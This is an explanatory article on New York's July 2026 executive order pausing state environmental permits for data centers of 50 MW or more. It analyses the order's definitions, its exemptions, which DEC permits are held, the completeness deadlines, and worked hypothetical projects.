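# New York's July 2026 Executive Order Pausing Permits for Large Data Centers: What Its Terms Mean

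## What was signed on July 14, 2026, and the permit system it acts on

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62 on July 14, 2026. It pauses certain state environmental permits for data centers that draw, or could draw, 50 megawatts (MW) of electricity or more. The Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC), which issues those permits, must leave most applications undecided until the state finishes reviewing how data centers affect the environment. Developers can still build if they already hold their permits or if their projects need none of the paused ones.

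According to Davis Polk's note to clients, *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), the Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) must hold in abeyance all applications for discretionary permits to build or expand a data center, neither granting nor refusing them. The pause covers applications that arrive after July 14 and older ones that DEC had not already determined complete. A complete application contains enough for formal review to begin, but it is still far from approval. The order does not cover permits from towns, cities and counties. The Associated Press report in ABC News, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026), described the order more broadly, as blocking construction of any new large data center for up to a year. While the pause lasts, it has much the same effect as a ban on a developer that cannot build without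 a DEC permit, but whether a developer needs one depends on the project.

### Data centers and the 50 MW line

A data center is a building, or a group of buildings on one site, full of computer servers that store and process data for users elsewhere. The order's definition is longer and exempts hospitals, universities and some other users. The industry calls the largest data centers "hyperscale". They house thousands of servers and use a great deal of electricity. The servers turn almost all of that electricity into heat, so these data centers usually also need a steady supply of water for cooling.

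Artificial intelligence has raised demand for large data centers in particular. Developers train a big AI model on thousands of specialized chips that have to sit close together because they work on the same computation. Each chip draws far more power than an ordinary processor. Once the model is in use, every answer takes additional computing. In New York, the effect shows up in requests to connect to the grid. Bloomberg Law's *New York Utility Says Queue for Large Power Users Has Tripled* (2025) quotes Sally Librera, president of the utility National Grid New York, on requests from large users, which had reached 10 gigawatts (GW; 1 GW is 1,000 MW), triple the figure a year earlier. New factories accounted for part of that growth.

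A megawatt measures a rate of use, in the way that miles per hour measure speed. To get an amount of electricity, one multiplies the rate by time. A year has 8,760 hours, so a facility that draws 50 MW in every one of them uses

50 MW × 8,760 hours = 438,000 megawatt-hours (MWh).

The average New York residential customer used 571 kilowatt-hours a month in 2024, or 6.852 MWh a year, according to the federal Energy Information Administration's (EIA) *2024 Average Monthly Bill*. At that rate, 438,000 MWh would supply about 64,000 households for a year, a little under 1 percent of the state's 7.4 million residential customers. Using EIA's *2023 Average Monthly Bill* gives about 64,500. New York homes use rather little electricity, and the same 438,000 MWh would supply only about 45,000 homes in Pennsylvania.

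The calculation gives the most electricity a 50 MW facility could use in a year. A real one would probably use less, since few run at full power all the time. But the order covers facilities that "consume or can consume" 50 MW, as the law firm Linklaters (2026) quotes it, so a site can meet the threshold on its capacity alone.

### The agencies

DEC issues the state's environmental permits, including permits for discharges into water and large water withdrawals. The order stops permit decisions only at DEC.

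The Public Service Commission (PSC) regulates utilities and decides what they may charge, and the Department of Public Service (DPS) is its staff. Hochul told DPS to prepare the environmental review, and the pause on permits, which a different agency issues, lasts until DPS submits it. Earlier in 2026, Hochul had already told DPS to begin a proceeding called Energize NY, which is meant to make data centers either pay more for their power or supply their own. The review is now part of that proceeding. DPS must also set up a working group on interconnection, the process in which engineers study how a large electricity user would affect the grid and then connect it.

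Empire State Development, the state's economic development agency, had 60 days to publish guidance for local governments to use when negotiating with developers over money, jobs and public works.

Those local governments still control zoning, site plans and building permits, and they can be stricter than the state. Hughes (2026), in *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*, reported that the Town of Brookhaven on Long Island was likely to pass its own 18-month moratorium.

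The New York Independent System Operator (NYISO), which runs the high-voltage grid, is a not-for-profit corporation, not a state agency. It studies how a large new user would affect the grid's reliability, but it does not approve the project or choose the site. The developer signs its connection agreement with the local utility.

### SEQRA and the two kinds of approval

The order relies on a much older statute, the State Environmental Quality Review Act (SEQRA), which requires state and local agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they approve, fund or carry it out. DEC explains the procedure in *The SEQR Handbook* (2019). An agency first checks whether the regulations exempt that type of project. If they don't, the agency fills out an assessment form and decides whether the project may do significant environmental harm. If it may, the next step is an environmental impact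 statement, a full study that must also consider alternatives and ways to reduce the harm.

That study begins with a draft scope, which proposes what the study will examine and how. After public comment on the scope, the agency publishes a draft impact statement, takes comments for at least 30 days and issues a final version. It then adopts a findings statement, which gives its written conclusions. Most impact statements cover one project on one site, but DPS has to prepare a generic environmental impact statement (GEIS) for data centers, a kind that covers a whole class of projects or a policy. The pause ends when DPS has submitted both the final GEIS and the findings statement.

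SEQRA requires an agency to act on what it learns from a review and allows it to refuse a project whose harm cannot be avoided or reduced. No central office enforces the law. DEC writes the statewide regulations but has no authority over how other agencies apply them; according to the handbook, "there are no 'SEQR Police.'" Anyone who may be harmed by a faulty review has to go to court.

SEQRA and the order both apply only where an agency has a choice to make. A discretionary permit is one that an agency may grant, refuse or attach conditions to, using its own judgment. For example, if a homeowner asks for a variance to build a garage closer to the property line than the zoning code allows, the zoning board may grant it, refuse it, or grant it on the condition that the owner plant a hedge along the fence. An agency has no such choice with a ministerial approval. DEC gives the example of a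 dog license, which the town clerk must issue if the owner shows proof of vaccination and pays the fee.

Under the SEQRA regulations, as published by Justia, a building permit is ministerial if the decision depends solely on whether the applicant complies with the code. But DEC treats the permit as discretionary if the law lets the inspector change the requirements for environmental reasons.

The pause covers many DEC environmental permits because DEC lists them as discretionary. Davis Polk cites registrations and coverage under an existing general permit for water discharges (a standing permit that any qualifying applicant can join) as ministerial decisions that can still go ahead. DEC might therefore have to hold one application for a site while processing another for the same site.

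A town's approval of a site plan is discretionary, so SEQRA applies to it, but the order does not pause it because the town is not DEC. A planning board can therefore continue its own review of a large data center while DEC's work on the same project is paused.

### The demand behind the order

Hochul based the order partly on two figures. NYISO's interconnection queue held nearly 12 GW of data center requests, and more than 8 GW of that had entered in 2025. Linklaters dates the total to May 2026. For comparison, statewide demand peaked at about 31 GW in 2025.

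NYISO's own count is for large users of every kind. NYISO's *Power Trends 2026* (2026) puts the queue on May 1, 2026 at 51 projects and 12,670 MW, and these include chip factories, hydrogen plants and other manufacturing. The independent monitor of NYISO's markets likewise gives "over 8 GW" for all large applications received in 2025, in NYISO MMU's *2025 State of the Market Report* (2026). Either nearly every request that year came from a data center, or the order attaches the name "data center" to a total that covers more than data centers. The growth is real in any case:

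| Date | Large projects in the queue | Combined demand |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6 | 1,045 MW |
| July 2025 | 29 | 6,055 MW |
| May 1, 2026 | 51 | 12,670 MW |

Developers will probably build only a small part of the 12,670 MW in the queue. A place in the queue means that a developer has asked for a study, not that it has committed to build, and it still needs permits, financing and customers. Of the 51 projects, NYISO listed one as under construction and 20 as still waiting for their first full study to begin. Its forecasters expect at most about 2,880 MW, less than a quarter of the total, to be running by 2040. Over the past decade, only about 500 MW of large users entered service in New York, most of them cryptocurrency miners, according to NYISO MMU.

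The forecast has not risen with the queue, either. In July 2025, NYISO expected between 2,500 and 4,000 MW of the queue by 2035. The queue has since doubled, but the top of the forecast has fallen and its date has moved back five years.

Even 2,880 MW would be almost six times what arrived in the past decade, and the grid has little capacity to spare. Since 2019, New York has lost 4.4 GW of generating capacity and added 2.9 GW. Most projects in the queue do not plan to build their own power plants or to cut their use when the system is under strain. The market monitor also warns that some of them can be built faster than new generation, and says that NYISO has no way to predict how many will be built in the long term. Some facilities are also missing from the queue. A user connecting to local lines must go through NYISO's process only above 80 MW, so a 60 MW data center could meet the order's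 threshold and never appear in the count.

### From June 4 to July 14

Before the governor issued the order, the Legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act on June 4, 2026. The bill would freeze state permits for one year, with a lower threshold of 20 MW. Dalban (2026), in *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*, noted that the governor's signature would make it the first statewide moratorium in the country. Hochul had until December to decide whether to sign it, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Lawmakers on Track to Halt Data Center Construction*.

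Hochul left the bill unsigned and signed the order instead, forty days after the vote. Her office told the Associated Press, ABC News' source, that the legislation was complex and needed more work. It told Hughes that settling changes with legislative leaders would take time, that an order could address residents' concerns sooner, and that she might still sign the bill. Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* that the bill had still not reached her in early December. Politics may also have played a part. Hochul was running for reelection in a year when Democrats wanted to show that they took high utility bills seriously, and her Republican opponent, Bruce Blakeman, opposed a statewide moratorium.

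On the day of the signing, Hochul gave her reasons in a press release that WebWire published as *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*. She said data center development threatened to raise power bills, drain the state's natural resources and "create uncertainty for New Yorkers". She wanted new facilities to meet consistent statewide standards, and companies that profit from building in New York to share the gains with residents. The release describes a pause of up to one year, after which projects may proceed if they meet the new standards and win their local approvals.

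The first of those reasons is an odd fit for the permits she paused, because DEC's permits cover air, water and land, and DEC has no say over what anyone pays for electricity. The PSC handles that, and its rules on how data centers must pay for or supply their power were still unfinished in July. The pause does not directly change bills, but it holds back new projects while the PSC and its staff write those rules.

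## Which facilities the order covers

A project falls under the order only if it meets the order's definition of a data center, and the 50 MW threshold is the last part of that definition. The law firm Carter Ledyard & Milburn, in *New York’s Data Center Moratorium* (2026), quotes nearly all of the wording. A data center is a facility, or a group of facilities on the same site or on contiguous (adjoining) sites, that houses computer servers, their components, or other computing or telecommunications equipment for handling data. The order adds three conditions, and a site has to meet all of them:

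- The equipment is in a facility with an uninterruptible power supply, specialized cooling for dense computing, "and/or" cybersecurity systems.
- It provides data storage, cloud computing or content delivery to customers, to the owner's own operations or to affiliated businesses, "oftentimes on a continuous twenty-four-hour cycle".
- It consumes or can consume "50 megawatts of energy or more".

An uninterruptible power supply is usually a bank of batteries that keeps the servers running for the few minutes backup generators need to start. Because of the "and/or", a site needs only one of the three supporting systems to meet this condition. A 50 MW computing site would almost certainly have at least one, so the condition excludes very little.

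The condition on services could exclude more facilities, and published summaries differ on it. Davis Polk's summary omits the order's word "oftentimes", which makes service on a continuous 24-hour cycle read like a requirement. Trinity Consultants' *New York Pauses NYSDEC Permitting with First Moratorium for Large Data Centers* (2026) keeps the qualifier, as "often". The difference would matter to a site that shuts down its servers for a few hours when the grid is under strain. With "oftentimes", the order describes round-the-clock service as what data centers usually do, so that site is still covered.

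The list of services also covers some kinds of AI work more clearly than others. Renting out chips over the internet is cloud computing, but a company that trains its own model on its own servers isn't selling storage, cloud computing or content. The definition would cover that company only if its servers count as providing one of those services to its "internal operations". DEC would probably say the servers count, even though the quoted definition does not mention AI, because demand from AI is a large part of the reason for the order.

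Hochul called the covered facilities "hyperscale" in her press release. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) says the term typically refers to facilities above 100 MW, but the order also covers facilities half that size.

DEC may require any applicant to state in writing whether its application relates to building or running a data center, and it can refuse to treat the application as complete until it has an answer (Kosek and Lee, 2026, *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*). A developer therefore cannot avoid the definition by leaving the words "data center" out of its application.

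### What "consume or can consume" measures

Accounts differ on whether the threshold is "over" 50 MW or 50 MW "or more". Davis Wright Tremaine uses both in one client alert. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) opens with "over 50 megawatts" but later gives the threshold as 50 MW, and WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026) uses "more than 50 megawatts". The wording that Carter Ledyard & Milburn quotes includes 50 MW itself. The difference affects only a site at exactly 50 MW, though a developer might well choose such a round number.

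The words "can consume" matter much more, and some summaries drop them. Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*, for example, describes the order as applying to data centers that "consume" 50 MW or more. But an unbuilt data center consumes nothing, so an order based only on actual use could never apply to permits for new construction, which this one mainly covers. *What New York’s Data Center Moratorium Means for the Wider US Market* (2026), by the research firm DC Byte, includes both halves of the phrase by referring to "actual or potential" demand.

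How much electricity a site can consume depends on what is counted. The computing load is the electricity that the servers, storage and network equipment draw. The whole-site load also includes cooling, lighting and the power lost in transformers and batteries. Contracted grid capacity is the most power the utility has agreed to deliver. It can be higher than the whole-site load if the developer has reserved room to grow, or lower if the site generates some of its own power.

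Engineers divide a site's total power by its computing power to get a ratio called power usage effectiveness. Suppose a site has 40 MW of computing equipment and a ratio of 1.3. The whole site then draws

40 MW × 1.3 = 52 MW.

If the developer has also reserved 60 MW from the utility so that it can expand later, the same site gives three different answers:

| What one counts | Amount | 50 MW or more? |
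|---|---|---|
| Computing load | 40 MW | No |
| Whole-site load | 52 MW | Yes |
| Contracted grid capacity | 60 MW | Yes |

At a ratio of 1.3, the developer would have to keep its computing equipment below about 38.5 MW to hold the whole site under 50 MW. If more efficient cooling lowered the ratio to 1.2, the original 40 MW of equipment would bring the site to 48 MW. The ratio also changes with the weather, because cooling takes more power on hot days. A site that averages 48 MW over the year could pass 50 MW on an August afternoon.

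The 50 MW figure most naturally refers to the load of the whole site. Davis Wright Tremaine, DLA Piper, and Beveridge & Diamond (in *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*) all apply it to the facility. This reading also fits the order's purpose, since a megawatt of cooling burdens the grid as much as a megawatt of servers.

A developer could argue, though, that the 50 MW threshold counts only the power used by servers. In Carter Ledyard & Milburn's quotation, the three conditions apply to things that "are in facilities containing" power and cooling systems, which describes servers better than it describes a facility. If the first condition is about the servers, the 50 MW condition in the same list should be too, and the cooling would not count. Trinity Consultants paraphrases the last condition in a similar way, as "Equipment that consumes 50 MW of energy or more." On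 this reading, the order would not cover the site with 40 MW of servers. But the definition also mentions "associated components", which might include cooling equipment, and Carter Ledyard's quotation omits some words just before the conditions that might change what they refer to. A developer that relied on the narrow reading without asking DEC first would be taking a real risk.

Contracted capacity has the least support in the order's wording, which refers to consuming electricity, not reserving it. It could still serve as evidence of how much a site can use. The New York Public Service Commission (2026) applies a "beneficiary pays" principle to new large users, so asking for more capacity can mean paying for more equipment. A developer that has contracted for 60 MW would therefore have some trouble persuading DEC that its site will never be able to use 50 MW.

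The quoted definition also doesn't say over what period consumption is measured. A site might draw 55 MW for ten minutes and 45 MW for the rest of the day. Florida's SB 484 also uses a 50 MW threshold, but applies it to the expected monthly peak, calculated from the highest average load over any 15 minutes, according to Florida State University College of Law's *The 50-Megawatt Threshold*. The law firm Cuddy & Feder describes the sites covered by New York's order as typically needing at least 50,000 kilowatts (50 MW) of "continuous electricity". If that were the test, the site with the ten-minute peak would fall outside the order. But the words "can consume" suggest that the peak counts, because a site that reaches 55 MW for ten minutes evidently can consume that much.

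Developers often build data centers in phases, so it matters when DEC measures how much power a site can consume. Suppose a data center will open with 30 MW of equipment in a building with the floor space and electrical substation for 90 MW. It could consume at most 30 MW on opening day, but 90 MW if DEC counts the planned phases. The quoted wording supports either answer. Starting small may not settle the issue, since Davis Wright Tremaine advises developers to check whether later changes to a project could require more environmental review.

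### The exemptions

The order exempts facilities "primarily used for" manufacturing, research, education or medical care, even if they use more than 50 MW. According to Davis Polk's summary, research includes quantum computing and biomedical research, while education includes accredited colleges and universities and Empire AI, a consortium of New York universities and research institutions that share computing power for AI research. Trinity Consultants describes the education exemption more narrowly, as covering accredited New York colleges and universities "engaged in academic research".

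The governor's office told WXXI News that hospitals, research centers and education facilities typically use less electricity. This suggests the exemptions won't let many large projects through, but it also means most of these users never needed an exemption. A hospital with a 2 MW server room, for example, is far below the threshold.

The manufacturing exemption keeps plants like the chip factory Micron is planning in the Syracuse area from being treated as data centers. A chip factory can use well over 50 MW, and it also has servers, backup batteries and cybersecurity systems. Without the exemption, a very literal reader could call the whole factory a data center because of the computers in a small part of it, if DEC counts the entire site's electricity. Greenberg Traurig's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting Pending Environmental Review* leaves manufacturing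 off its list of exemptions, but so many other firms include it that the omission is probably a mistake.

Phillips Lytle's *New York State Issues Data Center Moratorium* (2026), published on the day of the signing, describes the exemptions as covering data centers that "support" manufacturing, research, education or medical care. Later analyses mostly use "primarily", which makes the exemptions much narrower. A commercial data center that stores records for several hospitals supports medical care, but it is not primarily used for medical care if most of its customers are banks and video services. Nearly every large cloud provider has some hospitals, factories and universities among its customers, so "support" could exempt most of the industry.

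It is less clear whether the exemption covers private research. As the firms describe it, the exemption does not require the researcher to be a university or a nonprofit, and Hodgson Russ notes that the order defines research broadly. A drug company whose data center mainly simulates new medicines would have a good case that it does biomedical research, even though it hopes to sell the results. An AI company might argue that training experimental models is also research, and some of it plainly is. But DEC would have a strong reason to refuse to exempt a project on that basis alone, because the exemption could then cover many of the largest projects the order was meant to pause. The company would also have trouble claiming the exemption once it used the same chips to answer paying customers' questions.

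The bill avoids most of this problem. The New York State Senate's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026) excludes from its definition of a data center only facilities that a public research institution owns or controls and uses for research. It separately excludes manufacturing from the computing that counts toward the definition. DLA Piper writes that the bill and the order both exempt manufacturing, research, education and medical care, including Empire AI, but the bill's definition has no general exemption for education or medical care. A private university's 60 MW computing center could therefore be exempt under the order and covered by the bill.

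None of the firms explains how to decide what a facility is "primarily" used for. In ordinary English, the word means "mainly", so a site does not have to be devoted to research alone, and a small research program won't exempt a commercial site. For a site with two substantial uses, the answer may depend on whether DEC compares floor space, electricity, computing time or revenue. The published descriptions also don't cover a facility that gets its permits as a research center and later takes on commercial customers.

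### Hard cases

Phillips Lytle read the order as treating a group of facilities on contiguous sites as one data center. Under that reading, two 30 MW buildings owned by one developer on adjoining lots would count as a single 60 MW data center, despite the property line between them. If the buildings were a mile apart, they would count separately.

The order is harder to apply if the two buildings belong to unrelated companies. The bill combines facilities only if they are "under common ownership or control at the same site". JD Supra's *New York Proposes Moratorium On Data Center Permits* describes an earlier New York proposal that also covered affiliates under common control. The order's quoted definition, by contrast, includes neighboring sites and has no ownership test. Read literally, it could put a company's 30 MW project on hold because a competitor has one next door. DEC might avoid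 that by interpreting "group" to mean facilities with something in common besides a boundary, such as an owner, an operator or a shared substation. The quoted wording doesn't make clear whether such a link is required, or whether two lots separated by a public road are contiguous.

Dividing one building among many companies probably doesn't affect whether the order covers it. In a colocation data center, each tenant rents space for its own servers, and ten tenants with 6 MW each add up to 60 MW. Florida's statute expressly includes such tenants. New York's order has the same effect less directly, because it defines a data center by the facility, not the customer.

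An expansion can also take a site over the 50 MW threshold, as when a 40 MW data center adds 15 MW. The order pauses permits for "construction or expansion", and MeriTalk SLG, a news site on government technology, describes it as covering "proposed or expanded data centers" that can use at least 50 MW. If DEC counts the site's total capacity after the work, the expansion has to wait. The existing 40 MW can keep running because the order only holds up applications.

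The developer could reply that its project is only 15 MW. DC Byte and WXXI News both apply the 50 MW figure to data center "projects", which slightly supports that argument. The developer could also argue that a 40 MW site is not yet a "data center" as the order defines one, so adding to it cannot be the expansion of a data center. But the finished site would still be a data center of more than 50 MW, and DEC could call the work construction instead. A developer seeking to add 5 MW to a 60 MW site would have a weaker case, because the site already meets the definition and nothing in the published descriptions exempts a small expansion.

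The order's quoted definition uses the word "consume", and a data center that draws 60 MW from gas turbines on its own land consumes 60 MW even if it takes no electricity from the grid. Unlike that definition, the bill's requires that a facility receive electric, gas or water service from a utility or municipality, have applied for it, or have caused the provider some expense. A data center that burned gas from a utility would meet this requirement, but one with solar panels, batteries and a private well might not.

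Counting only contracted grid capacity would understate the size of a data center that generates some of its own power. A 60 MW site that generated 20 MW for itself might contract with the utility for only 40 MW. Counting everything the on-site plant can generate could overstate the size. If the turbines can produce 60 MW but the data center can use only 30 MW and sells the rest, the data center is a 30 MW facility.

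If a separate company owns the power plant and applies for its own permits, the order may not pause its application. The order covers applications to build or expand a data center, and a power plant is not a data center. But according to Trinity Consultants, DEC may ask whether an application "relates to or involves" a data center, and the honest answer would be yes. That answer would give DEC the information it needs to look into the connection, but would not necessarily require DEC to put the application on hold. The firms do not say how DEC should decide.

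A cryptocurrency mine might fall outside the definition because of the list of services. A mine is a building full of computers that perform calculations to earn digital coins. It may use 60 MW, but it doesn't obviously provide storage, cloud computing or content delivery. If its owner replaces the machines with AI chips and rents them out, the facility sells cloud computing and meets the definition, even if it uses no more electricity. The bill's wording, which includes "computing infrastructure", would probably cover the mine before that change.

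The order then stops the conversion only if it counts as "construction or expansion". A new cooling plant or a new building would look like construction. Replacing the machines inside an existing building looks much less like construction, and it is not an expansion if the site's capacity stays the same. The owner may not need to settle this question, because the order has no effect on a conversion that needs no new DEC permit.

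The last case is a commercial data center that leases part of its space to a university. If the university takes a tenth of a 60 MW facility, the facility is still primarily commercial by any measure, and the tenant's exemption does not extend to the landlord. If the university instead leases 60 percent of the floor for equipment that draws only 20 MW, the facility is mainly a university's by floor space but two-thirds commercial by electricity use. Electricity seems the better measure because the order sets its threshold in megawatts, but the published wording does not require DEC to use it.

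The case is more complicated if the university has its own 25 MW building next to a 35 MW commercial one. DEC could exclude the university's building because it is exempt, and the order would then not cover the commercial building, at 35 MW. Or DEC could first combine the two, for a total of 60 MW, and then consider their primary use together. The commercial building would use more than half of the electricity, so the order could then cover the university's building as well.

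## Which permits stop and which continue

A data center developer needs DEC's approval only for particular things the project does to the air, water or land, and the order delays a project by holding up those approvals. A data center that pumps cooling water from a lake and runs a power line through a wetland may have to wait until the state finishes its review, while one of the same size in an old factory on city water and sewer lines might not need a paused permit at all.

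Davis Wright Tremaine names wetlands, air, water and stormwater permits as ones the order may hold up. Each has a different trigger:

| DEC approval | What usually triggers it | What may avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Air permit | Exhaust from backup generators or on-site gas turbines | Keeping emissions low enough for a registration |
| Water withdrawal permit | Pumps that can take 100,000 gallons a day or more from a lake, river or well | Buying water from a public supplier |
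| Discharge permit | Releasing wastewater or used cooling water into a lake, stream or groundwater | Sending it to a public sewer |
| Stormwater permit | Clearing or digging up an acre of land or more | Reusing an existing building |
| Wetlands permit | Building in a state-regulated wetland or within 100 feet of one | Moving the building or the power line |

Air permits are probably the hardest to avoid. Backing up the full load of a 50 MW data center with 2.5 MW diesel generators takes at least 20 of them. They run only during tests and power failures, but DEC also considers how much they could emit. An owner can often stay under the limits by agreeing to run the generators for fewer hours. A data center that burns gas all year to make its own power has much less room to cut its hours.

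### Three questions for each permit

According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, the order holds up a DEC permit only if the project needs it, the approval is discretionary, and DEC had not determined the application complete before July 14, 2026. But a single missing permit can be enough to stop a whole project.

A developer that had no permits on July 14 can still go ahead if its applications were complete. Some news reports were unclear about this. Hughes and Chayes (2026), in *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York*, wrote that the order applies to large data centers that had not yet received permits to begin construction, a description that covers too many projects.

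Unlike the bill, the order does not exempt projects already under construction, according to DLA Piper. A half-built data center could therefore have to wait for a permit it still lacks, while an unbuilt one moves ahead because DEC finished checking its application in June.

### How an application becomes complete

The Uniform Procedures Act sets a common timetable for DEC's main permits. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2024), a free-market think tank, lists water protection, wetlands, air pollution, waste and mining among the programs the act covers. DEC can ask for more information even after an application is complete.

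To get that far, an applicant must meet DEC's regulation *General requirements for applications*, which requires maps, construction plans and, where they apply, an explanation of how the project fits the state's limits on greenhouse gases and a plan for involving nearby disadvantaged communities. The SEQRA requirement will probably take a large data center the longest to meet. The agency leading the environmental review must either have concluded that the project will do no significant harm (a negative declaration) or have accepted a draft environmental impact statement for public review.

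That lead agency is often a town planning board or county body, so a developer's position on July 14 could depend on how quickly a local board had worked, even if the developer had sent DEC everything else months before. The regulation also requires a developer to file all its DEC applications for a project together unless it shows good cause not to, so the applications will often be at the same stage.

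The statute, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Time periods for department action on permit applications*, sets deadlines for DEC. The regulation *Departmental action on applications* allows more time to check "delegated" permits, which DEC issues in place of federal ones:

| What DEC must do | Deadline | If DEC misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether the application is complete | 15 days after receiving it, or 60 if the project needs a delegated permit | The application counts as complete |
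| Decide on the permit without a public hearing | 90 days after the application is complete | The applicant can send a notice by certified mail, and if DEC doesn't decide within five working days, the permit counts as granted |
| Decide on the permit after a public hearing | 60 days after DEC receives the full hearing record | The same |

DEC has only 45 days to decide on projects it classes as minor, according to Public.Law's *Minor projects*. DEC still uses its judgment on minor permits, so they are not ministerial, and none of the law firms describes an exemption for them. If a project needs both major and minor permits, DEC treats them all as major.

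A large data center is unlikely to get a permit automatically because DEC missed its decision deadline. If another agency is leading the SEQRA review, the deadline is suspended until DEC receives any final impact statement and findings that SEQRA requires. Automatic approval is also unavailable for some air and hazardous waste permits where it would conflict with DEC's federal authority to issue them.

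A missed completeness deadline is more likely to matter. Suppose DEC received a wetlands application on June 22 and didn't reply within 15 days. The law would have treated the application as complete on July 7, a week before Hochul signed the order. But DLA Piper and Hodgson Russ both say the order spares applications that DEC had "determined" to be complete, and DEC made no determination in this example. The governor's press release, which Orleans Hub reprinted in *NY puts one-year moratorium on large-scale data centers* (2026), instead says "deemed", the statute's term for completeness by default.

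The developer has the better argument in that case, because the statute makes the two kinds of completeness equivalent and the opposite reading would let DEC benefit from its own lateness. But the developer might not gain much by winning, because the regulation does not waive SEQRA for an application that becomes complete by default.

Developers with incomplete applications also risk losing them if they simply wait for the pause to end. If an applicant does not answer a notice of incompleteness within a year, DEC may send a second notice, and if the applicant does not respond within 15 days, DEC treats the application as withdrawn. Sending the missing material normally starts a new 15- or 60-day period. The courts would have to decide whether the order can suspend deadlines set by statute.

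### What can still go ahead

Once a developer has its local approvals, it could start on parts of a project that need nothing from DEC, but lenders may hesitate to finance a building whose generators have no permit. Hodgson Russ warns that the local approvals may also be hard to get, because nobody yet knows what requirements will follow from the GEIS.

Hodgson Russ calls DEC's ministerial approvals, such as registrations and general permit coverage, "a potentially significant path forward". Most projects would use the general permit for construction stormwater, which sets standard rules for keeping mud and polluted runoff out of nearby water. Davis Wright Tremaine lists stormwater permits among those the order may pause, but the two firms don't necessarily disagree. Davis Wright Tremaine may mean the individual permits required for sites that don't qualify for the general one.

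Coverage under a general permit may also not be enough for a developer to start work. The Albany port district once asked to begin preparing land for a wind tower factory under the construction permit, although it still lacked an air permit and an individual discharge permit. DEC (2022) handled the request as an exception. This suggests that a data center developer waiting for a paused air permit would probably also need an exception to start clearing land under the general permit. DEC would have little reason to grant one for a project it had been told to put on hold.

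Renewals are less certain. Kosek and Lee think the order does not affect renewals of permits that DEC has already granted to projects under construction, because it covers only applications DEC had not determined complete and does not mention renewals. But a renewal application filed in August is also an application that DEC had not determined complete by July 14. The order's reference to "construction or expansion" supports their reading better, since a developer that renews a permit on the same terms is not expanding anything, although a permit to fill land for a half-finished building is clearly a permit for construction.

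The bill also weakens Kosek and Lee's reading. According to DLA Piper, the bill expressly exempts renewals and reissued permits, and Hochul's office had that text when it issued an order without the exemption. Kosek and Lee warn that DEC could read the order more broadly in its guidance than the order's text supports, and they advise owners to ask DEC about each permit.

If DEC holds up a renewal, the owner may still be able to keep operating. New York's State Administrative Procedure Act generally keeps an existing permit in force while an agency considers its renewal, as long as the owner sent a sufficient application on time. The owner could then continue under the old terms but could not use the renewal to get permission for more water or generators.

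### Asking applicants about data centers

DEC's power to ask whether an application involves a data center matters because many permit applications don't reveal what a building is for. An application to fill part of a wetland might describe only an access road, and one to pump lake water might come from a separate company that owns the pipes. Kosek and Lee say this power is mainly what extends the Order's reach.

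Lying would be risky because DEC's general application rules already make it a crime to knowingly give false written statements. A vague answer could be harder to deal with. For instance, a landowner preparing a site for sale might truthfully say it has no tenant. It would have trouble denying that its application involved a data center if it were negotiating with a data center company, but it might deny this in good faith if it merely hoped to attract one.

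### Can local SEQRA reviews continue?

Beveridge & Diamond writes that the order "bars, at least temporarily, project-specific SEQRA reviews for data center applications." If that bar applied to every agency, the exception for local permits would have very little effect, because a planning board cannot approve a large data center's site plan without a SEQRA review.

The firm is right about some projects. If DEC leads the review, or is the only agency with a decision to make, putting the application on hold probably stops the SEQRA review too. But none of the firms describes the order as applying that instruction to a town or county. A planning board that leads a review can still hold hearings, accept a draft impact statement and adopt findings. The developer might want the board to move quickly, because the developer will need that work to make its DEC applications complete once the pause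 ends.

A local board might still choose to wait, because the GEIS will study many of the same effects and a board that finishes first could have to revisit its work. The developer could object to the delay.

### Four invented projects

A company might plan to put a 60 MW data center in an empty factory that already has city water and sewers. It would dig up less than an acre and limit its generators to so few hours that they need only an air registration. All its DEC approvals would be ministerial, so the pause wouldn't affect the project, though the city could still refuse it.

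A second company plans a 120 MW campus on farmland beside a river. In March 2026 it applied for air, water withdrawal and discharge permits. In April DEC told it that the applications were incomplete because the town had not yet accepted a draft impact statement. The town accepts one in September, which would normally have supplied what the applications lacked. But because the acceptance comes after July 14, DEC must hold all three applications while the town continues its own review.

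The timing works out better for the developer of an 80 MW data center that needs a power line through a wetland. The town issued a negative declaration, and on July 10 DEC told the developer that its application was complete. If DEC holds no hearing, it has until October 8 to decide. In August, the developer adds gas turbines to its plans and applies for an air permit, which DEC must put on hold because the application is new. The developer can still build the power line if DEC approves it, but must wait for the turbines or give them up. Adding the turbines may also force the town to review the project again.

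Finally, suppose a 70 MW data center has been under construction since 2025 with every DEC permit it needs, and one of those permits expires in early 2027. On Kosek and Lee's reading, DEC can renew it. If the owner also asks to double the water it may pump so it can add a second building, that is a request for an expansion, which the pause would almost certainly cover.

### Lansing

TeraWulf, a data center developer, wants to build a data center at a retired coal plant on Cayuga Lake in Lansing, north of Ithaca. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Hochul Signs Moratorium on Data Center Permitting* (2026) put the project at 400 MW and said it had no approved permits. The town's planning board had found the site plan incomplete in April. That suggests the SEQRA work was not far along, but it does not settle the status of any DEC application.

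A week after the signing, TeraWulf told the Rochester Beacon that the order did not affect the town's review or change the company's expectations for a project it had always planned to develop over many years (*Data center opponents see executive order as partial win*, 2026). Allison DeSario of No Data Center FLX, a local opposition group, answered that the company had only a zoning approval and no permits from anyone. Both can be right, because the town's review can continue even if the company later finds that it needs a permit DEC won't process.

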